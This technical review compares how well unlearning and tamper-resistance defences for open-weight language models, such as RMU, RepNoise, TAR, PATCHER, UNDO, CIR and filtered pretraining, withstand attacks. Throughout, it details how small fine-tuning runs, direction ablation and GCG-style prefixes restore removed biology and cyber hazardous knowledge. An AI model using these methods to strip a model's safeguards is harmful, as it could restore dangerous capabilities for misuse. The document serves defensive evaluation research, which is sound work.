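Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. They trained LoRA adapters at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, with three passes over 5 to 1,000 texts. The texts came from the biology forget set, the general biology papers in the retain set, or Wikipedia.

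Fine-tuning the RMU model on ten retain-set texts for 30 steps raised its accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 61.6%. The original model scored 64.4%, so this restored about 92% of the accuracy RMU had removed. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than two points. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set texts fully restored accuracy on WMDP biology.

The attacked model got about 400 more of the benchmark's 1,273 biology questions right, and the attack can't have taught it those answers. The ten texts had at most 1,024 tokens each, and the retain set excludes the papers in the forget set. Łucki and colleagues call these texts unrelated, but they are still about biology. RMU probably disturbs some ordinary biology text too, as the losses in introductory virology suggest, and training on such text would then push the model to remove the disturbance.

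The researchers ran the same kind of attack on two other versions of Zephyr-7B. They trained one with negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent, and the other with DPO to refuse questions about the dangerous subjects. The refusing model is a useful comparison because refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology in percent.

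| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After 10 texts from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After 5 texts from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

RMU held up worse than ordinary refusal training. The researchers attacked NPO and refusal training with multiple-choice versions of the texts, but attacked RMU with plain prose. If anything, this should have made the attacks on the other two models more effective, because their training data had the same format as the test. NPO held up best, although part of its resistance may come from general damage to the model. Its MMLU score was 52.1% before the attack, compared with 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original model.

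The cybersecurity results for RMU were similar. Fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set raised accuracy from 27.7% to 41.7%, less than one percentage point below the original model's score.

### Recovery without any training

Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without changing any weights. Like Arditi and Chughtai, they blocked the direction that RMU had added to the activations, but they estimated a separate direction for each layer instead of one for the whole network. Accuracy on biology reached 64.7%, slightly above the original model. Blocking the directions in layers 5 to 7, where RMU makes its changes, was enough. So Arditi and Chughtai's recovery seems to have been partial because their estimate of the direction was poor, at least judging by multiple-choice accuracy.

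The full recovery requires comparing the unlearned model with the original. Using only the unlearned model, the researchers reached 54.6%, which still shows that much of the knowledge survived.

They also found a text prefix that raised RMU's accuracy to 53.9%. Standard GCG, which had failed against RMU, adds its string after the question, but the modified version puts it before the question so that the model doesn't recognize the subject as hazardous. The search requires access to the weights, but it used only six benchmark questions, and the resulting prefix worked on the others. However, the prefixes that restored the most accuracy did not always restore fluent conversation, and conversational answers were often wrong and overconfident. Restoring multiple-choice accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily make the model useful to an attacker.

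### Training on some facts and testing others

A real attacker may well have some of the dangerous material and want the rest. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) examined this case by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others that can't be inferred from those.

Suppose a defender tries to remove 200 facts from a model, and an attacker then trains the model on 100 of them. The tester asks a four-option question about each of the other 100. If the weights no longer contain these facts, the model should get about 25 right by guessing, however well it has learned the first group. If it gets 60 right, it must have retained some knowledge of the facts it was not retrained on. Training and testing on the same 100 facts would not show this, because even a model with no trace of them could learn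 them during training.

RMU and two other methods failed this test, according to Łucki and colleagues' summary. The attack is more realistic than one that uses only general biology, because it trains the model on the kind of material that RMU had suppressed.

The design depends on the facts being independent. A model trained on the fact that a bacterium forms spores, for example, could infer that it survives boiling. A tester can check for this by taking a model whose training data included none of the facts and training it on the same first group. If its score on the second group rises above chance, the groups aren't independent. This control is easy to run with invented facts but difficult with real biology, because most language models have already been trained on some of it.

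Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared many defenses and attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. A tampering attack changes the model's weights or activations instead of just its prompt. Łucki and colleagues report that an earlier version of this work tested eight methods for removing capabilities, including RMU, and found all of them vulnerable to some extent. That work applied existing attacks to every defense, whereas Łucki and colleagues adapted their attacks to the specific defense. Standard attacks make comparisons easier but can miss weaknesses specific to one method. Huu-Tien and colleagues' paper on RMU robustness cites other ways that forgotten knowledge has returned, including rounding the weights to fewer bits.

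### The same attack on every model

The 2026 paper on convergence rates has the most direct comparison of RepNoise and RMU. Rosati and colleagues took models published by other groups, many by Che and colleagues, and fine-tuned all their weights on 1,020 WMDP biology questions. They tested each model on 255 other questions and stopped training when accuracy passed 60%, when perplexity on ordinary text doubled, or after 510 steps (three passes over the data in batches of six).

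The table gives the average number of steps over three seeds. If a model had not passed 60% by step 510, its final accuracy is in parentheses. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO and NPO-SAM are variants of NPO. The last row shows a model whose developers filtered hazardous text out of its pretraining data.

| Model | Accuracy before | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
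|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never unlearned | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 510 (49.9%) | 63 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 510 (45.6%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
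| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | – | – | 510 (47.6%) | 126 |

At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, RepNoise and RMU each needed 40 steps, compared with 30 for the original model. Forty steps use 240 questions, less than a quarter of the training set. TAR needed 126 steps, about four times as many as the original model but still less than one pass over the questions.

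The step counts combine recovery with new learning, because even the original model starts below 60%. It has to gain about 12 points, while RMU has to gain 34 and RepNoise 27.5. RMU needed only about ten more steps than the original model, despite having 22 more points to gain. If RMU had removed that knowledge, the attacker should have needed much more training to replace it. This comparison with the original model partly separates recovery from learning, but less cleanly than Deeb and Roger's experiment, because the test questions cover the same field as the training questions and may share facts with them.

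### What the cap hides

At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise, RMU and TAR all have an entry of 510, but their final scores differed widely. RMU reached 55.8%, well above the score of the original model before any training. RepNoise ended within two points of the original model's score, and TAR's score barely changed. If the threshold had been the original model's score instead of 60%, RMU would have failed at this learning rate too. That threshold would measure recovery better.

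The cap also distorts some averages. GradDiff's average of 223 steps at $5\times10^{-6}$ has a standard deviation of 248, which would fit two runs of about 80 steps and one still below 60% at step 510. When the researchers repeated the experiment for another table, GradDiff took 126 steps on average. Rerouting's average of 300 steps at $10^{-6}$ also appears to include a run that reached the cap. In both cases, the true average could be higher, but the typical run was much shorter than the average suggests.

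### A learning rate the attacker need not use

Rosati and colleagues chose $10^{-6}$ as the lowest learning rate because no model reached 60% within 510 steps at anything lower. Rates above $3\times10^{-5}$ made training unstable. The first column of step counts therefore shows the weakest attack that still works on an undefended model, and an attacker can avoid the delay by choosing a higher rate. (For the filtered model, even the unfiltered version needed a rate of at least $10^{-5}$, so the two lower rates were not a fair test.)

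Two further experiments suggest that the model still has the knowledge and that relearning is delayed at $10^{-6}$ because the updates are too small. In one, the researchers applied SpecDef to 20 layers, amplifying the largest singular values only tenfold. The RepNoise model then passed 60% in 26 steps and the RMU model in 23, compared with 20 for the original model. At that strength SpecDef speeds up relearning, so an attacker can use it too.

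The other experiment replaced the usual AdamW optimizer with ones that use the curvature of the loss. With AdaHessian at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, RMU passed 60% in 183 steps and the original model in 146. The defenses did better against another optimizer, Muon. At its highest learning rate, the original model took 190 steps, RepNoise 410 and RMU 633. But the attacker chooses the optimizer, so the better results against Muon offer little protection.

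### What ten steps are worth

The step counts at $5\times10^{-6}$ suggest the researchers measured accuracy every ten steps. If so, an entry of 30 means a model passed 60% between steps 21 and 30, and an entry of 40 means between steps 31 and 40. The true difference between RMU and the original model could then be anything from 1 to 19 steps.

The accuracy is uncertain too. With 255 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about three points, so a few lucky answers can end a run one check early. Repeated tests of the same model can give quite different step counts. ELM took 20 steps at $3\times10^{-5}$ in the main table and 33 in another table, where the standard deviation was 23. There is also some doubt about which original model was used for comparison. The main table calls it Llama-3.1-8B, while the appendix names Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base and gives its accuracy as 51.0%.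 In a separate set of runs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct took 26 steps at $5\times10^{-6}$ and 16 at $3\times10^{-5}$.

A gap of ten steps suggests that the attack worked about as well on the defended model as on the original. More frequent checks and more seeds might show that the gap is real, but it would still amount to only about 60 additional training questions. RepNoise and RMU also perform about equally. They tie at $5\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and at $3\times10^{-5}$ RepNoise's lead of ten steps is smaller than its standard deviation of 15. The table gives no reason to prefer either for protecting biology knowledge.

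A fairer summary uses the learning rate that works best for the attacker on each model. At those rates, the original model takes 10 steps, ELM 20, RMU 23, RepNoise 30 and TAR 66. TAR's lead is large enough to be real, and the attacker needs more than six times as many steps as with the original model. But 66 steps still require fewer than 400 questions.

RepNoise is meant to protect refusals, so biology questions may not show it at its best. The same paper also trained a RepNoise model on harmful answers from BeaverTails and counted the steps until more than 60% of its answers were harmful. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, RepNoise took 216 steps, compared with 96 for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. At $3\times10^{-5}$, RepNoise took 63 steps and the undefended model took 40. At $10^{-6}$, the undefended model reached the threshold and RepNoise never did. This is a clearer delay than in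 the biology test. But part of the difference could come from the underlying model if Rosati and colleagues used the published RepNoise model that Qi and colleagues attacked, which is based on Llama-2.

Rosati led both this study and the original work on RepNoise. He had no obvious reason to make his own earlier method look weak, which makes the RepNoise results more credible. But the paper also introduces SpecDef, which looks better if every older defense fails. The study reduces this concern by using published models and by changing the order of the training data between seeds, which Qi and colleagues had shown to be important. Łucki and colleagues independently support the RMU result, using a different base model, different training data and LoRA adapters.

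### Why the score before the attack is a poor guide

The models with the lowest WMDP scores did not take longest to relearn, which suggests that a low score does not mean the knowledge is gone. ELM had the lowest score, below the 25% expected from guessing, but was among the first to pass 60% at every learning rate. SimNPO started 13 points higher and took almost twice as long at $5\times10^{-6}$. Across the nine unlearned models, the rank correlation between starting accuracy and steps to reach 60% at that rate is about 0.2. With so few models, this is indistinguishable from zero, and if lower scores meant longer protection, it would be negative.

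The model with filtered pretraining data started at 40.8%, higher than any of the unlearned models, yet took 126 steps at $3\times10^{-5}$, while none of the others needed more than 66. It has a different base model, so the step counts aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model can answer some questions correctly through general knowledge or good guessing while having little hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover.

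The refusal-trained model in Łucki and colleagues' experiment shows the opposite. It scored 27.9%, lower than RMU, although it was trained only to prefer a refusal over the correct option. WMDP doesn't count written refusals, but this training directly lowered the probability of the correct letter. Fine-tuning on ten biology texts brought the score back to 57.0%. A developer who chooses RMU's settings by WMDP accuracy alone may therefore just be choosing the vector that most lowers the correct letter's probability.

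## What can be added when scrambling alone does not hold

Fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate overcame both RepNoise and RMU after about 40 training steps, so a developer who needs more resistance has to add something to them. Researchers have trained models against simulated attacks, copied a defended model's behavior into another network, limited unlearning to certain directions in activation space, and removed dangerous text before pretraining. Most of these additions use much more compute than the scrambling itself or reduce the model's general ability much more.

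### Rehearsing the attack

TAR combines scrambling with simulated attacks. For hazardous knowledge, its first stage is a method called random mapping. The defender uses a hash function to assign each token a fixed random vector $r$, and trains the activations $h$ of dangerous text to line up with these vectors at every layer:

$$1 - \left|\frac{h \cdot r}{\|h\|\,\|r\|}\right|$$

Random mapping trains the activations for "virus" and "protein" toward different random directions, whereas RMU uses the same direction for both. If training reached these targets exactly, an activation would identify the current token but contain no information about the words before it. A second term in the training objective keeps the ordinary language-modeling loss low on harmless text.

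The second stage looks for weights $\theta$ that stay safe after an attack:

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Before each update, the defender fine-tunes the model on dangerous text for 64 steps and measures the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ at several points along the way. Differentiating through all 64 steps would take too much computation, so TAR uses an approximation. If an attack moves a weight from 2 to 3, TAR calculates the gradient at 3 and applies it to the original weight, as if every attack would add exactly 1.

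When *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* first used $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ to raise the attacker's own loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attack quickly recovered. The final version instead rewards high entropy, so that the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attacks. But as described earlier, Qi and colleagues still found an early spike in the loss, which they removed by increasing the learning rate more gradually.

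The developers also trained models with only one of the two stages. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The general score excludes biology-related subjects, and the last column is an average over 26 attacks, most of which used 500 steps of full fine-tuning.

| Version | General knowledge (MMLU) | WMDP biology before attacks | WMDP biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
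| No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both stages | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The durability comes from the simulated attacks. Random mapping makes almost no difference to the score after an attack. It mainly lowers the score of the released model, and reduces general knowledge by about eight points.

In the version without random mapping, attacks meant to restore biology accuracy instead lowered it from 47.3% to 35.5%. The developers acknowledge that where TAR resists an attack, the attacked model also does badly on general knowledge. Some of TAR's resistance is therefore the kind of collapse seen in the Qwen models defended with RepNoise. The same collapse could affect a legitimate user whose data contains some of the forbidden material. Fine-tuning on clean data seems safe, since training on economics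 texts raised the economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and the WMDP biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

TAR protects best against the kinds of attack simulated in its training. An early version failed against an attack that used harmless and dangerous text in separate phases, which left the model with an average WMDP score of 58.7%. Adding a similar attack to the training lowered the score to 29.7%. All the simulated attacks used full fine-tuning, which may explain why fine-tuning with LoRA adapters could still break the defense.

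The gains are smaller for refusals. After five attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. The rate was 74.5% with RepNoise, but on an older Llama model. Before any attack, harmful requests succeeded more often with TAR (31.4%) than with ordinary refusal training (14.7%).

With one simulated attack per update, the 750 updates for hazardous knowledge require 48,000 attack steps. The developers used eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each and list the computing resources needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

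### Longer attacks, used more than once

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes long simulated attacks cheaper by reusing them. Its method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the original model for several steps to give safe answers both with and without that change:

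$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

After $k$ such steps, the defender simulates a new attack and repeats the process. PATCHER doesn't scramble activations, so a developer could start it from a RepNoise model, but would need to test the combination separately.

The researchers justify the longer attacks with a bound on $\sigma$, the relative error in the gradient that the defender uses. For a real attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps and a simulated one of $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, no longer than the real one,

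$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ bounds the ratio of their gradients. An error below 1 means a small enough update will improve the model's safety after the attack.

Suppose the three constants are 1, the learning rate is 0.001 and the attacker takes 500 steps. Ignoring the smaller terms, a simulated attack of 64 steps gives a bound of 0.94, and one of 500 steps gives 0.5. Reusing the 500-step simulated attack for 100 defense steps adds only 0.05 to the bound. But if the attacker takes 1,000 steps, the bound is 1 even when the simulated attack also takes 1,000. The derivation also assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's own data and learning rate, which a developer releasing weights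 cannot know.

In the main experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, PATCHER worked well against full fine-tuning on BeaverTails. Attack success rates on three sets of harmful questions were 18% to 27%, compared with 39% to 59% for a baseline with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% reported in the abstract come from this attack. When the attacker trained on Toxic-DPO instead, the success rates were 71%, 16% and 57%, compared with 76%, 25% and 71% for the baseline. TAR did worse than the baseline in all nine combinations of attack data and test questions.

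*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reports that TAR and SEAM, two defenses built to withstand fine-tuning, can fail without any fine-tuning.

### Copying the behavior into a damaged network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to separate a model's behavior from the knowledge in its weights.

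Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but the one that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean much faster. Since the outputs were nearly the same, the difference had to be in the weights. A developer therefore can't tell from a released model's answers how well it will resist relearning.

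The practical method is to unlearn first and then distill the result into a fresh network. The student is trained on the teacher's outputs, not its activations, so it copies the suppressed behavior without the hidden structure behind it. On both Korean and arithmetic, distillation made RMU and two other unlearning methods more resistant to relearning. However, distillation can't restore abilities that the scrambling has already damaged. On arithmetic, where the aim was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the RMU teacher scored only 62% on the retained operations, while the best teacher scored 80%.

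Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which only partly damages the unlearned model before distilling into it:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, a weight of 0.8 shrinks to 0.6. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the student's weights are completely random. Unlike RepNoise, UNDO damages the weights directly, including those that support useful abilities, so distillation then has to repair those abilities.

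Higher values of $\alpha$ gave more resistance but required more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. The models had only 100 and 300 million parameters, but the tests were otherwise demanding. The researchers ran 500 relearning steps at each of ten learning rates and reported the attacker's best result.

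RepNoise's protection weakened substantially under the stronger attacks in the same comparison, but the researchers may not have used its best settings. They took $\alpha$ as the weight of the noise term and $\beta$ as the weight of the ascent term, the reverse of what the RepNoise algorithm indicates. In all eight configurations they tried, the noise weight was at least as large as the ascent weight, whereas in the original algorithm it is a thousand times smaller.

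UNDO did less well on hazardous knowledge. The researchers applied it to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and repaired the model with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used to train it originally. This took about seven hours on one H200 GPU. The resulting models were harder to retrain on WMDP material than the unlearned ones, but their MMLU accuracy was about five points lower. Other methods did about as well on resistance and general ability combined. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting that had worked on the small models, MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 25%, the level of random guessing.

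The researchers blame the short repair and expect a company with the original training data and more compute to do better. That is plausible, since at $\alpha = 0.6$ the small models needed about 20% and 35% of their training data. For Gemma-2-2B, 20% would be 400 billion tokens. The method makes the most economic sense for a company that already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one, because unlearning then adds little to the cost.

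### Which directions to change

Rosati and colleagues proposed applying RepNoise's noise only to the main directions of the harmful activations, but later work on unlearning gives a reason to do nearly the opposite.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) argues that the main directions mostly carry general information that harmful and harmless text share. An update computed to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. An attacker's training data contains the same general features even when it lacks the forgotten fact, so fine-tuning can repair them. This would explain how ten passages of ordinary biology restored most of the accuracy that RMU had removed.

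The overlap arises because a weight matrix's update for one token is the outer product of the gradient $g$ at the module's output and the activation $a$ at its input. The update's effect on another input $a'$ is therefore proportional to $a \cdot a'$. Suppose the France sentence has the activation (5, 1, 0) and the Spain sentence (5, 0, 1). An update computed from the France sentence changes the response to France in proportion to 26 and to Spain in proportion to 25. If the defender first removes the shared first coordinate from the France activation, leaving (0, 1, 0), the update changes the response to France in proportion to 1 and does not affect the response to Spain.

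CIR finds the shared directions automatically. It computes the mean and the principal components of the activations entering each feed-forward block, and removes them before calculating the update:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{m})\,\hat{m}, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is the mean scaled to length 1, and the $p_i$ are the principal components. Sondej and Yang treated the gradients the same way. They removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and found that any number between 12 and 48 worked about equally well.

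The loss resembles representation rerouting but acts on feed-forward outputs, as RepNoise does, and uses a dot product rather than cosine similarity. A model can lower the cosine similarity by adding a large random vector, which leaves the original content in place. Adding a vector at right angles to the original does not lower the dot product.

CIR can in principle use any unlearning loss, but it probably works poorly with RMU because removing the average gradient also removes much of the shared push toward RMU's random vector.

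Sondej and Yang stop training as soon as the loss on Wikipedia text rises by 0.1%. In 50 unlearning runs, they found that fine-tuning could generally undo unlearning done after the loss passed such a threshold, but not unlearning done before. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest value that fit this pattern, so it may not carry over to other models.

They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, with three simple sentences for each WMDP fact. As in Deeb and Roger's experiment, the attack made 100 passes over 80% of the facts, and the test covered the other 20%. After the attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was more than 30 times that of representation rerouting, and CIR had disturbed general performance 30 times less. The first ratio is so large partly because rerouting's effect had almost disappeared. Its exact value means little, since 20% of the 112 biology questions outside the development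 set is only about 22.

The method takes less than three GPU-seconds per fact, or a little over eight hours for 10,000 facts. Its main limitation is that the defender has to list the facts. Someone with documents containing the removed facts can also teach those facts to the model again.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the 6.9-billion-parameter models mentioned at the start after filtering most of the dangerous text out of the training data. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from the WMDP biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.

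The stricter version of the filter discarded all suspicious documents. The weaker version also did this for the main training data, but in the final phase it passed suspicious documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. This lowered the share of discarded documents in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs and used less than 1% of the training compute. However, a developer with a finished model would have to repeat pretraining on filtered data, and pretraining here used 550 billion tokens.

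The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the comparison models, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The comparison models had been trained with representation rerouting (which the paper calls circuit breaking), in some cases combined with training against disturbed activations. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because they considered it expensive and delicate.

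The 10,000 steps can't be compared directly with the 126 steps that a filtered model lasted in the relearning test by Rosati and colleagues, because that attack also taught the model the format of the test and stopped at a fixed accuracy. Still, lasting 10,000 steps in one test is not a general guarantee. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP biology before any attack, so it is uncertain how well filtering would work for a more capable model.

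A model trained on filtered data lacks dangerous knowledge, but it can still use that knowledge if someone puts a dangerous document into the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. Representation rerouting helps because it disrupts the processing of dangerous text wherever the text comes from. The two defenses therefore complement each other, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt. Fine-tuning probably removed the rerouting, and the documents then supplied the knowledge that filtering had removed.

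Filtering would do less against harms that need no specialized knowledge, such as pickpocketing. Refusals would still need a defense such as RepNoise or PATCHER.

In theory, distillation and filtering have one advantage over methods that only slow an attacker down. The limit theorem discussed earlier describes how to restore fast training, but restoring it doesn't supply knowledge the weights no longer contain.

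### Costs and results

| Addition | What it costs | What it was shown to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 48,000 simulated attack steps on eight A100 GPUs; 8–13 points of MMLU | Most full fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps in its developers' tests; not LoRA or a gradual increase in the learning rate |
| PATCHER | Repeated long simulated attacks, each reused for several updates | Full fine-tuning on BeaverTails; much less protection against Toxic-DPO |
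| Unlearning, then distillation (UNDO) | 60–80% of the compute for retraining at full strength; about 5 points of MMLU in a cheap version on Gemma-2-2B | 500 steps at ten learning rates on very small models; only partial protection on WMDP |
| Noise on the main directions only | Unknown | Not tested |
| CIR | Under 3 GPU-seconds per fact, plus a list of the facts | 100 passes over related facts, without the tested facts themselves |
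| Filtered pretraining data | Under 1% of training compute, but only as part of a new pretraining run | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text; not documents in the prompt |
| Filtering with representation rerouting | The same, plus training the adapters | Better protection against documents in the prompt; not fine-tuning and documents together |
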